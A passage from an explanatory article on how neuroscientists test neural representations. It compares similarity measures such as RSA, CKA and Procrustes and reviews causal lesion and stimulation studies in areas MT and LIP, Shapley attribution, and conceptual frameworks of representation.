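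Whether area 2 represents the apples differently depends on what the tripled response means. Nine ordinary ripeness neurons and one colour neuron would produce the same distances as (3s, n). RSA, CKA and Procrustes therefore count the share of a population devoted to a feature as part of the representation, while regression doesn't. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021), fitting weights to the networks' features improved their match to the human inferior temporal cortex by 124%, because the networks had useful features but not in the proportions found in the brain.

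Two more areas show what the measures have in common and where regression depends on direction. Suppose one area has a neuron that responds s + n and another that responds s − n, relative to its resting rate. Both neurons respond to ripeness and colour together. Another area has only a ripeness neuron. Compared with area 1, they score:

| Second area | Regression from area 1 | Regression to area 1 | Procrustes | CKA | RSA (Pearson) |
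|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3s, n) | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| (s + n, s − n) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The mixed area gets a perfect score on all of these measures, although none of its neurons responds like a neuron in area 1. Its responses also form a square, but one that is larger and turned by 45 degrees. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen give a similar example of populations with very different tuning and identical distances. A measure has to match individual neurons to detect this difference in tuning. *Soft matching* finds the best pairing of neurons, allowing one neuron to be shared among several if the areas have different numbers of neurons. Averaging the correlations between paired neurons gives 0.71 for the mixed area and 1 for (3s, n).

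Regression from the network predicts the ripeness-only area perfectly, but regression from that area explains half the variance in the network. So a network can predict a brain area very well while containing a great deal that the area lacks.

### Networks matched to the human cortex

In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used RSA on high-resolution fMRI data from eight people who looked at thousands of photographs of scenes. They divided each hemisphere into 180 regions and made a dissimilarity matrix for each region. They also made one for every layer of 37 pretrained networks, giving the photographs to vision models and their captions to language models.

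The early visual cortex best matched the shallowest layers of the vision models, while regions on the side of the brain that respond to motion and bodies best matched the deepest layers. Language models, which were given only text, matched these side regions better than the vision models did, but scored around zero or below in the early visual cortex.

The score alone doesn't explain why a language model matches the cortex. Captions mention people and animals, so the model could match a region that only separates photographs with people from photographs without them. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found some evidence for an explanation of this kind. How well a language model's first layer matched the cortex almost completely predicted how well its later layers matched it (r = 0.97), which suggests that the match comes from coarse content instead of the way a sentence combines its words.

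For each region, they reported a network's score at its best layer. This is common, but it gives networks with more layers more chances to score well. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that choosing the best layer accounted for 46% of the apparent advantage of many-layered speech models over single-layer baselines. The progression from shallow to deep layers across the cortex doesn't depend on that advantage, but a ranking of networks could depend on it.

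### Which measure tracks a real difference

By 2021, researchers had noticed that popular measures gave conflicting results even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting point learn similar representations. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed testing whether a measure changes when a network's behaviour changes and stays the same when it doesn't. CKA has trouble staying the same. According to Khaous and Wisniewski, Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that one can make CKA take arbitrary values with little effect on what a network computes.

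In the apple example, suppose area 1 gains a third neuron that fires three spikes for apples with a misleading colour, and no later stage uses its output. Behaviour stays the same and the original two neurons respond as before, but CKA between the old and new versions of the area is only 0.16.

Bo and colleagues ran a broader version of the test on 19 vision networks. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on its activations and compared the classifiers' answers and mistakes across 20 sets of images. They tested whether pairs of networks with similar representations also behaved similarly. The correlation between representational and behavioral similarity was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for regression. Regression had the weakest correlation partly because it is so flexible that it barely distinguished trained networks from untrained ones.

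That result favours measures of geometry, but only for behaviour that a linear classifier can produce from the activations. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that a different readout might favour a different measure.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, judged measures by another standard: whether they give higher scores to networks of the same family than to networks of different families. A family here means an architecture and a way of training it. They expressed the separation as d′, the gap between the average scores within and between families, in standard deviations. Across 35 vision networks, it was:

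| Measure | Separation of network families (d′) |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |

Measures that allow more flexible fits separated the families less well. In fMRI data from four people, they were also worse at telling visual regions apart.

But separating families is a questionable goal. Bo and colleagues found that trained and untrained networks behaved very differently, while convolutional networks and transformers behaved much alike. The behavioural measure that best separated architectures reached a d′ of only 0.61. A similarity measure that separates them sharply may therefore be detecting differences that have little effect on the networks' behaviour. The same doubt applies to Wu and colleagues' own proposal, which combines several measures and reached a d′ of 12.42. The fMRI test is easier to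 defend because there are independent anatomical reasons to think that the regions differ.

A third way to test a measure is to generate data from a known network and see whether the measure identifies that network. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this for regression-like fitting to behaviour. They used 4.5 million trials in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a weighted recombination of the network's features to those choices, and several networks then predicted the choices about equally well. They then used each fitted network to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as the human ones, and compared how well all 20 networks predicted them.

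The network that had generated the choices should have ranked first, but it did so less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million training trials, and less than half the time with 100,000, which is closer to the size of an ordinary experiment. One network often ranked first when another had generated the choices. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Restricting the fit made the networks easier to tell apart, but they then predicted human choices much less accurately.

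Comparing networks with a real brain is harder than this test, because no candidate network is the brain. However, Avitan and Golan simulated choices rather than neural recordings, which contain many measurements per stimulus and might identify the source more reliably. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) claims that good predictions of inferior temporal activity are a poor measure of how well a network matches that area. Avitan and Golan's result supports the narrower claim that when several networks predict about equally well after flexible fitting, the best predictor may owe its lead to the fitting.

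One way to decide how much flexibility to allow is to compare animals with each other. Two monkeys' neurons in the same visual area don't correspond exactly, but some transformation should map one animal's responses onto the other's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) builds a comparison method on this idea. If matching two monkeys requires rescaling their neurons but not arbitrarily recombining them, then comparisons between a network and a brain should allow only rescaling. The choice of transformations then doesn't depend on which network a researcher favours, but the method requires good recordings of the same area from several animals.

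### Reorganised neurons and vowel categories

One experiment from 2026 suggests that the standard measures miss something important, while another from the same year suggests that the choice between them hardly matters.

Bertram and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training objective pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit, whereas neurons in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. To compare how the neurons were organised, the researchers treated each neuron, rather than each stimulus, as a point, placed according to its responses to the stimuli. Specialised neurons form separate clusters, and less specialised ones form a continuum. A measure called Gromov–Wasserstein similarity then compares the shapes of two such clouds of points.

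| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

All the scores are for comparisons with ordinary networks, and none of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant.

The mixed apple area shows why this is possible. Changing from (s, n) to (s + n, s − n) changes what every neuron responds to but keeps all the distances between apples in proportion. The specialised networks also behaved slightly differently. On heavily blurred digits, they were right 28% of the time, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that RSA, CKA and Procrustes can miss how a population is organised, but weaker evidence that missing it leads to wrong predictions about what a network will do.

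Before applying any measure, researchers must choose which stimuli to compare and how to group them. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this choice with vowels, because phoneticians can describe the differences between vowels from the sound alone. Each vowel has a position on a plane whose axes are the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They used the distances on that plane as a reference to score 27 representations of speech in 15 languages, including trained networks, untrained networks and simple descriptions of the sound's frequencies.

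Pretrained networks matched the reference better than the simple frequency descriptions did, by 0.0545. But across random sets of five English vowel categories, this gap differed by 0.146 on average between two sets, more than two and a half times the original gap. The number of categories had almost no influence on the average gap. Limiting the draws to sets about as spread out as those in real languages removed only a fifth of the variation.

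How the vowels were grouped also affected the scores. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised every representation's score, but by 0.12 for the weakest six and only 0.03 for the strongest six, so the coarse categories made poor models look better than they were.

The choice of measure made relatively little difference to the broad ranking of networks. The rankings produced by RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.97. Much of this agreement came from easy cases, such as placing untrained networks below trained ones. Without the untrained networks and other controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

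The figure of 0.146 also comes from sets of only five vowels, which give ten distances each. The rankings of all 27 representations had a correlation of 0.54 between one set of five and another, compared with 0.93 between sets of 14. So with larger sets of stimuli, researchers can trust the order of the models more than the size of the gaps between them, but some languages, such as Spanish, have only about five vowels to compare.

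RSA, CKA and Procrustes are all based on the distances between responses, so they ignore nearly the same differences. That is why they gave similar results in the vowel experiment and all failed to detect the reorganised neurons in the digit experiment. Their agreement is therefore weak confirmation of a result. Bo and colleagues compared a wider range of measures, including regression and soft matching, and found an average correlation between them of only 0.58.

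The choice of stimuli affects all of these measures because it determines which distances they compare. For example, the CKA between an area that responds only to ripeness and one that responds only to colour is 0 with the four apples, where ripeness and colour are unrelated. It is 0.64 with the earlier hundred apples, 90 of which had a colour that matched their ripeness. If every ripe apple were red and every unripe one green, CKA and every other score would be 1.

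### Whether hard tasks make the choice unimportant

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that, for some networks, the strictness of the measure matters less than it seems. They prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that match under linear regression must also match unit by unit, apart from rescaling. The theory is named for the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

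The proof depends on a step between layers. In many networks, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero if it is negative, so its response has a kink at zero. A weighted sum can shrink a kink or combine it with others, but an invertible linear mapping can't erase or move it. Suppose two networks match linearly both before and after this step. If one network's units were mixtures of the other's, such as s + n and s − n instead of s and n, their kinks would fall in different places and the match after the step would fail, so each unit must correspond to a single unit in the other network.

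This applies only to units whose kinks the task requires. If the task requires at least m such units in a layer of d units, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units match. The guarantee covers the whole layer when a hard task requires every unit, but it may cover very few units when the task is easy. Another theorem states that for networks without redundant units, a match at the final layer implies a match in the earlier layers, except in vanishingly rare cases.

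Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot". Their results limit this conclusion, because RSA and CKA remain sensitive to duplicated and rescaled units. Two networks can contain the same kinds of unit in different numbers and have quite different geometry, as with the nine ripeness neurons. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that removing differences in the number and scale of units would reveal a common core. They cite correlations of 0.64 to 0.73 between regression, RSA and CKA across a set of networks as evidence that the measures already partly agree.

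Yamins and Nayebi also dispute what Bo and colleagues' results mean for networks that perform well. Many of the networks in that study had random weights and performed badly, so the theory doesn't cover them. Yamins and Nayebi predict that, among networks that do a hard task well, regression should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

Both kinds of digit network solved the task equally well and had nearly the same geometry, but their neurons were organised differently. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since recognising digits is easy and the networks may have had units to spare. But a researcher can't infer a unit-by-unit match from a high score without evidence that the task was hard enough. The inference is even more doubtful for brains, because Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real brains lack redundant neurons and whether learning tends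 to avoid the rare exceptions.

### What a similarity score leaves open

A high score doesn't show which feature the two systems represent. An area that triples its response to colour and one that triples its response to ripeness get exactly the same scores when each is compared with area 1. Their dissimilarity matrices differ, since the first has large distances between red and green apples and the second between ripe and unripe ones. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen explain that if noise is equally strong in every direction, the distances determine how well a decoder can recover any feature. Researchers lose the information about features when they reduce the comparison of two matrices to one number.

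A high score doesn't even show that both systems carry information about the feature that matters for a task. Suppose one area responds (s, 3n), so that a decoder could read ripeness from it without error, and another responds only to colour and carries no information about ripeness. CKA between them is 0.99, because colour accounts for nearly all of the variation in both. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports the same problem with recordings from five experiments on monkeys. Artificial data were adjusted until they scored as similar to the recordings, and regression and CKA could give high scores to data that did not encode the variables the monkeys' tasks depended on.

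A similarity score also doesn't show whether either system uses the information the two share. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that as representational similarity approached 1, two representations almost always supported similar accuracy. That is good evidence about what a decoder could extract from them. But two networks could have identical responses in one layer while the later layers of one use only ripeness and those of the other use only colour. Every measure would give that layer a score of 1, even though the networks would sort the apples differently.

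Low similarity scores are no easier to interpret. The same paper found that representations with low similarity often supported similar accuracy, as areas 1 and 2 would for anyone judging apples. It is safer to infer a difference in representations from a difference in behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, points out that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises only in the final step that produces the answer.

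## Testing whether the brain uses a response

Information, decoding accuracy and similarity scores describe a response but not what happens to it afterwards. Pohl and colleagues call a response *functional* when later processes that rely on information about a feature get that information from the response. In the apple experiment, a ripeness response is functional if the participant uses it to decide whether to eat. This is a causal claim, and a response can carry plenty of information about ripeness without causing anything.

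Suppose half the apples are ripe, and three brain areas each fire for 80% of the ripe apples and 20% of the unripe ones. Area A controls the choice, so the participant eats an apple whenever A fires. Area B's errors are unrelated to A's, and B sends no output. Area C receives a copy of A's signal and also sends no output.

| | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ripeness | 80% | 80% | 80% |
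| Agreement with the choice | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Share of ripe apples eaten when the area fires | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of ripe apples eaten when the area is silent | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Effect of silencing the area | Participant stops eating | None | None |

All three areas have a sensitivity to ripeness of 0.28, so a decoder would do equally well on each. Area B agrees with the choice more often than chance only because ripeness influences both. We can see this by looking only at ripe apples, which the participant is just as likely to eat when B is silent as when it fires. For areas A and C, firing is still related to the choice among ripe apples, and only an intervention can tell these two areas apart.

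### Predicting choices from an unchanged stimulus

Some images look different from one moment to the next although nothing on the screen has changed. Dots on a transparent rotating cylinder, projected onto a flat screen, form two sheets that move in opposite directions. The image doesn't show which sheet is in front, so the cylinder seems to turn one way and then the other.

Pohl and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which monkeys reported which way such a cylinder was turning while researchers recorded from the motion area MT (the middle temporal area, also called V5). When depth cues made the direction clear, 68 of 109 neurons preferred one direction of rotation. Half of those 68 also responded differently to the same image depending on which direction the monkey reported, and 27 of these 34 fired more when the monkey reported the neuron's preferred direction.

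The image cannot explain these differences, so the neurons are not like area B, but they could still be like area C. A neuron that contributes nothing to the choice can still predict it if the neuron shares random variation with neurons that do contribute, or if a signal about the choice reaches it from elsewhere. Pohl and colleagues describe an example of the second possibility from Wilming and colleagues (2020), who found that activity reflecting the choice travelled from motor areas back to early visual areas.

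The same doubt applies to orientation in the primary visual cortex (V1). The activity of single V1 neurons predicted which orientation a monkey would report somewhat better than chance, even when the image contained no orientation. Pohl and colleagues think this suggests that random variation in V1 causes the reports, but feedback from the decision could produce the same result.

### Information shared by stimulus, response and choice

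A cell that tracked the participant's hunger would predict choices among equally ripe apples without carrying information about ripeness. So researchers need to check that a response is related to both the feature and the choice. Even that is not enough, because the two relations may involve different information.

Suppose ripeness and colour are unrelated, and the participant eats every red apple and no green one. A cell fires one spike if the apple is ripe and one more if it is red. Its spike count carries 0.5 bits about ripeness and 0.5 bits about the choice. But the choice depends only on colour, so the cell's information about ripeness does not affect it.

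*Intersection information* is meant to detect this by measuring how much information the feature, the response and the choice have in common. For this cell it is zero, because the choice carries no information about ripeness. But intersection information doesn't establish that a response causes the choice. Areas A and C have identical responses, so they must get identical scores, and even area B shares some information with both ripeness and the choice. As Pohl and colleagues point out, observational data can't rule out that an unrecorded response causes the choice.

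### Damaging area MT

The classic test case is motion direction in MT, where more than 90% of neurons prefer a particular direction and neighbouring neurons tend to share that preference. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) combines lesion, recording and stimulation experiments that used a single task. A monkey watched a patch of dots, some of which moved together while the rest moved at random, and then looked towards one of two lights to report the direction. The monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

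In 1988, Newsome and Paré injected a toxin into the part of a monkey's MT that responds to one region of the visual field. The next day, the monkey's thresholds on the affected side were three to eight times as high as before. Its thresholds on the other side had not changed, so poor motivation or attention could not explain the deficit. It could still judge the orientation of a stationary pattern on the affected side at the same low contrast as before. A second monkey showed the same results.

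With daily practice, the monkey recovered completely within a week. A researcher who first tested it then would have found no sign that MT mattered. The injection had destroyed only 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex, so the rest of MT could have taken over. Another monkey lost all of MT on one side. Its thresholds improved after the first week but remained permanently elevated, so pathways outside MT must have compensated for part of the loss. The absence of a lasting deficit is weak evidence that a healthy brain doesn't use an area.

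A deficit in motion judgements after damage to MT is also ambiguous. Newsome and colleagues note that MT might only supply a steady, unspecific drive to another area that holds the direction signals. Damage to MT would then impair the judgements even if no other area got direction information from it.

Studies of number have a similar limitation. According to Pohl and colleagues, magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex impaired people's processing of number, and inactivating number-sensitive neurons there stopped monkeys from responding to number. This shows that the task depends on those neurons, but not whether they respond to number alone or to a mixture of number and size, because removing a mixed signal could impair the task just as much.

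### Stimulating area MT

If MT supplies the direction signal, its neurons must be sensitive enough to support the monkey's performance. Newsome and colleagues recorded 60 neurons while monkeys did the task. For each neuron, they imagined an observer who compared its spike count with that of an otherwise identical neuron that preferred the opposite direction, and chose the preferred direction of whichever fired more. In one session, this observer's threshold was 4.4% of dots moving together, compared with 6.1% for the monkey. For 76% of the neurons, the two thresholds were within a factor of two.

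The researchers then looked for places in MT where nearby neurons preferred the same direction. On a random half of the trials, they increased these neurons' activity by passing a small current through the electrode while the dots were on the screen. If later brain areas use this activity to judge direction, the monkey should report the neurons' preferred direction more often on the trials with current.

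Stimulation significantly changed the monkey's choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted the choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. If the current had only disrupted processing, and shifts were equally likely either way, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about one in 35 million.

At one site, stimulation changed the choices as much as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction would have. At another site, the equivalent was 20.1%. Both figures are larger than the 6.1% that the monkey in the recording example needed to reach its threshold.

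The current probably did not simply push the eyes towards one of the lights. The preferred direction and the position of the lights varied from site to site, so no particular eye movement went with a particular direction of motion.

It is less certain how far the current spread. Earlier work suggested that it directly activated neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode. Newsome and colleagues could check preferred directions only along the electrode's path, so at some sites they almost certainly stimulated neurons with other preferences to either side. Two results suggest that the effect was still local. In one case, stimulating two sites that were only 250 micrometres apart but had opposite preferred directions biased choices in opposite directions. Stimulation also had little or no effect when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not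 cover.

Stimulating one brain area can also affect others. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating the frontal eye field, an area that helps control gaze, increased the information that neurons in visual area V4 carried about the stimulus. A change in behaviour may therefore depend on areas far from the electrode.

Stimulation can also test the interpretation of the cylinder experiment. In *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013) stimulated MT while two monkeys judged rotating cylinders. Boosting rightward motion only in front favours one direction of rotation, and boosting it only behind favours the other. Boosting it at every depth would favour neither, since one sheet of dots always moves right.

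Stimulation had a significant effect at 31 of 48 sites, mostly in the predicted direction. In one monkey, two sites preferred rightward motion, but one preferred it near and the other far, and stimulating them had opposite effects on the reported rotation. These results make it much less likely that MT merely receives a copy of a decision made elsewhere. They also show that a well-chosen intervention can help identify what a signal carries, because a signal for motion alone or depth alone would not produce the reversal.

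### Separating evidence from a decision in area LIP

Stimulating the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, also changes monkeys' decisions about moving dots. Many LIP neurons respond when a monkey is about to look at a particular place. While the monkey decides which light to look at, these neurons fire faster as evidence for choosing the light in that place accumulates.

Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, stimulated 24 LIP sites in two monkeys, which could answer as soon as they were ready. One of the lights the monkeys could choose was at the place the stimulated neurons preferred. Stimulation made the monkeys choose that light slightly more often, an effect equivalent to adding 2.1% coherent motion for one monkey and 1.0% for the other. It also made those choices faster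 and the opposite choices slower. Stimulation never triggered an eye movement directly, and it did not change reaction times when the monkeys only had to look at a single light, which suggests it affected the decision and not just the movement.

LIP stimulation had a large effect on speed compared with its effect on choice. Among sites with similar effects on reaction time, MT stimulation shifted choices by an average of 11.1% coherence, compared with 1.6% for LIP stimulation. Hanks and colleagues explained the difference with a *diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence adds up over time until the total reaches one of two limits and triggers the corresponding choice.

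They fitted the model to one monkey's data from each area. In the fit, MT stimulation increased the evidence arriving at each moment by an amount equivalent to 9.3% coherent motion. LIP stimulation left the incoming evidence unchanged but moved the running total 16.9% of the way towards one limit.

In a simple version of the model, with no overall motion in the dots, a head start of 16.9% increases the chance of the favoured choice from 50% to 58%. On average, it makes decisions for that choice 12% faster and decisions for the other choice 10% slower. Extra evidence at each moment would instead speed up both kinds of decision equally.

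Stimulating either area changes which direction a monkey reports, but the two responses probably have different roles. MT neurons seem to provide evidence about motion, while LIP neurons seem to carry the accumulated evidence for one eye movement. A researcher who measured only choices could easily have concluded that both represent direction. This distinction assumes that the diffusion model is roughly right. The experiment also shows only that added LIP activity can influence the decision, not that the decision needs LIP.

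The MT result also eases the worry that stimulation produces unnatural activity. The electrode delivered 200 pulses a second to all the neurons around it, whereas moving dots make each neuron fire at its own irregular times. But the current affected choices and reaction times much as extra moving dots would have. Later areas seem to have used the artificial activity as evidence of motion, despite its unnatural timing.

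### Place cells and delayed effects

Stimulating place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location, can do more than bias a choice between two options. In a 2020 experiment described by Pohl and colleagues, Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells for a location where the animal had started a run or received a reward. The animal then behaved as if it were at that location.

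This fits the idea that the brain uses the cells' activity as information about location. It also fits the idea that the activity signals a reward there, since the animal had learned what to do at those places. Some place cells follow the position of a reward instead of a fixed point in the room.

An experiment by de Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) makes the reward explanation less likely. While an animal slept, they stimulated a reward pathway in its brain whenever a chosen place cell fired. After waking, the animal headed for the place where that cell normally fired. The cell's activity must have linked the reward to that place, even though the animal was not there when the link formed.

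The sleep experiment also shows that a response can matter without immediately affecting behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who memorises the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. At first the memory has little effect on how the person responds to the language, but it becomes useful as they learn more. Silencing it early on might have no effect an experimenter could observe. The same is true of something a person holds in working memory but never needs.

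Such a response can still count as functional if it affects memory or another internal process. To show that it does, a researcher has to find that process or wait for the behaviour to change. A negative result shows only that the response was not needed during the test.

### Activity and contribution in a model network

Silencing one neuron at a time can be misleading when several do the same job. Suppose two neurons follow ripeness perfectly, and the participant eats an apple if either fires. Silencing either neuron alone changes nothing, but silencing both stops the participant from eating. Someone who tested each neuron separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

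The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the credit more sensibly by averaging what a neuron adds to each possible group of the others. Here, each neuron adds everything if the other is absent and nothing if it is present, so each gets half the credit.

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used this method on an artificial network of 36 connected units trained to continue a chaotic signal. They removed many combinations of units and calculated how much each unit contributed to the output at every moment. They then compared these contributions with the units' activity.

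A unit's activity and its contribution to the output were often very different. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was considerable. Other units had very similar activity but very different contributions. Activity and contribution rose and fell together in some units and moved in opposite directions in others. They also differed in a second network, which produced waves of adjustable frequency.

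The mismatch arises because the units affect each other. The network's output is a weighted sum of their activity, so a unit's direct effect always follows its own activity. But removing a unit also changes what the remaining units do. This network fed its output back into itself, so small changes could build up. The result is good evidence that activity can be a poor guide to contribution, but we can't tell from two small networks how often this happens in brains.

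A neuron can also contribute a lot to a response without providing information about the feature being studied. Suppose the participant eats if either of two neurons fires, and one neuron fires for every apple while the other fires only for ripe ones. The Shapley calculation gives the first neuron full credit for each unripe apple eaten and half the credit for each ripe one. Its contribution varies with ripeness, even though its activity carries no information about ripeness.

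Fakhar and colleagues cite two brain studies as further evidence that decodable information may have no causal role. One found task-related information in regions of the macaque brain that were causally irrelevant to the task. They summarise the other as showing that decodable information in the fusiform face area is causally irrelevant to behaviour. That summary is too broad if it includes information about faces, since there is evidence that stimulating or damaging the area disrupts face perception. The area could still carry other information that the brain does not use.

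### What the frog's response is about

Even when experiments have firmly established what a response causes, it can remain unclear what the response represents. The optic tectum, a visual structure in the frog's midbrain, responds to small dark moving spots and controls the frog's attempts to catch prey. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs treated cardboard cutouts as prey when the cutouts were shaped and moved roughly like worms. This suggests that the frog relies on shape and movement, not on anything that distinguishes a worm from cardboard.

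Researchers still disagree about whether the response means something like "frog food" or "small moving object". It misrepresents the cardboard if it means "frog food". If it means "small moving object", it is accurate, and the mistake lies in the frog's tendency to snap at such objects.

Damaging the tectum can't show whether its activity means that food is present or that something small is moving, because the frog would stop catching prey either way. Stimulating the tectum can't show this either, because the frog would snap at nothing in both cases. Showing the frog more objects would reveal more about what triggers the response, but each mistaken snap would still fit both readings.

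Experiments can rule out some other readings. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke could change how a frog catches prey for reasons unrelated to what the neural activity represents. If stimulating exactly the neurons that normally respond to a worm made the frog strike at the corresponding place, that would be much better evidence that the frog uses the response as information about something there. Deciding whether the response represents "food" or "small moving object" requires a theory of what determines content, such as one based on what the response evolved to do.

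## Frameworks that try to unify the concept

Experiments on the frog leave open whether its response is about food or about small moving objects. Researchers face a similar gap whenever they use measurements to claim that neural activity represents something. They have to decide which measurements matter, whether one can make up for another, and what would count as an error by the brain. Four frameworks published since 2000 offer guidance on these decisions. All of them cover how neural activity relates to the world and what effects it has, but they differ on whether a representation needs both.

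### Content, function and purpose

In their 2000 review, deCharms and Zador described two components of a representation. Its content is what the neural activity is about, and its function is what that activity does for the animal through its effects on later processing and behaviour. Requiring a function excludes activity that merely correlates with a feature. But it doesn't explain how to tell a correct response from a mistaken one, since both can have effects.

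*Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) adds the requirement that a representation serve a goal. On this account, a neural representation correlates with its content, has a characteristic effect on behaviour, and serves a goal through that behaviour. (Ben Baker is also the first author of the three-level framework discussed below, with different co-authors.) Kording told Wojcik (2022), in *Defining Neural 'Representation'*, that such an account is needed because the word "might mean something very different from one professor to another".

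An earlier draft, Baker, Lansdell and Kording's *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (2021), shows why identifying what a neuron represents requires considering purpose as well as correlation. Many animals flee from a dark shape that grows quickly in their field of view. Suppose one such shape in ten is a predator, and a neuron fires for all of them. Its firing coincides with a growing dark shape every time but with a predator only one time in ten, so correlation alone suggests that the neuron represents the shape. But the shape itself is harmless, and fleeing from it makes sense only because it is sometimes a predator.

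The draft also had a fourth criterion, exclusivity, which is not among the three aspects in the published version. It required that removing the representation should block the behaviour. Parts of the brain would often fail this test. The monkey's recovery of its motion judgements within a week of damage to area MT would count against MT, and two neurons that did the same job would both fail because removing either one would not block the behaviour.

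Even with all three aspects, the account may count too many things as representations. The heart cells in Brette's example fire faster when an animal runs faster, their firing helps the animal keep running, and the heart's function is to supply blood. Anyone who doubts that these cells represent running speed needs a further condition, perhaps that the animal uses the activity to guide what it does. The 2021 draft also sets aside representations of the brain's own variables, such as the accumulated evidence that neurons in area LIP seem to carry.

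### Four dimensions of evidence

Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for representation into four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They don't try to define representation itself. Researchers who describe their results using these dimensions could see what evidence a line of research still lacks and compare studies that used different methods.

The framework also covers methods other than decoding, encoding and intervention. Dissimilarity matrices provide more information about sensitivity and invariance than about specificity, because researchers usually average the responses to each stimulus first, which removes the random variation that specificity depends on. The framework also applies to the drop in response to repeated stimuli. A response that recovers when *s* changes is sensitive to *s*, and one that stays low when only *n* changes is invariant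 to *n*.

Pohl and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have followed this scheme implicitly. They find tests of all four dimensions in each of three research areas: orientation in the visual cortex, number in the parietal cortex and location in the hippocampus. Researchers still dispute whether the parietal response to number is invariant to size, but both sides accept that invariance matters.

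These research programmes are famous and mature, and were chosen partly because they shaped the methods that the framework describes. A harder test of the framework would be a field where researchers call activity a representation after a single decoding study and never test its function.

The framework also has no rule for combining the dimensions. Suppose one response has a sensitivity of 0.9 and no effect on anything, while another has a sensitivity of 0.3 and controls the participant's choice. Pohl and colleagues can describe the difference exactly, but their framework doesn't determine which response is the better candidate for a representation.

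Critics have replied to an earlier version, Pohl, Walker and colleagues' *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024). Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey object that calling the activity a "causal mediator", a link in the chain from stimulus to behaviour, explains and predicts just as much. Krakauer and Ramsey want evidence about how higher-level computations use the activity before anyone calls it a representation.

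In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa questions the emphasis on recordings. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats have cognitive maps, because maps would explain how they found their way through mazes. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky did not report place cells until 1971, so Tolman had evidence for a representation without having measured any neural response. The framework published by Pohl and colleagues partly allows for this. They accept that behaviour can show what an individual is sensitive to and which features interfere with one another, but specificity cannot be determined without measuring how much the neural response varies.

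### Three levels without a single definition

Baker, Lange and colleagues separate three ways of using the word "representation". At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, as long as the statistical relation is not spurious. At Level 2, the state must be potentially usable, because its information bears on the system's goals, because a later process could read its format, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state.

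Level 2 introduces the animal's goals, which determine whether information is useful. Activity that carries fine detail about wall texture is not useful to a rat looking for the way through a maze, but the same activity becomes useful if the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. Information can be useful whether or not its format makes it easy to read. The retina's information about objects is useful but hard to read, while a later area's information about wall texture might be easy to read but irrelevant to the task.

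The appropriate level depends on the research question, so higher levels are not inherently better. Someone studying the mathematics of a code may need only Level 1, while someone explaining a decision needs Level 3. The levels also aren't nested, because an imagined event that carries no information about the present state of the world can fail at Level 1 and still count at Level 2.

The table sets the frameworks side by side.

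| Framework | What counts as evidence | Where format enters | Where goals enter | Whether error is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
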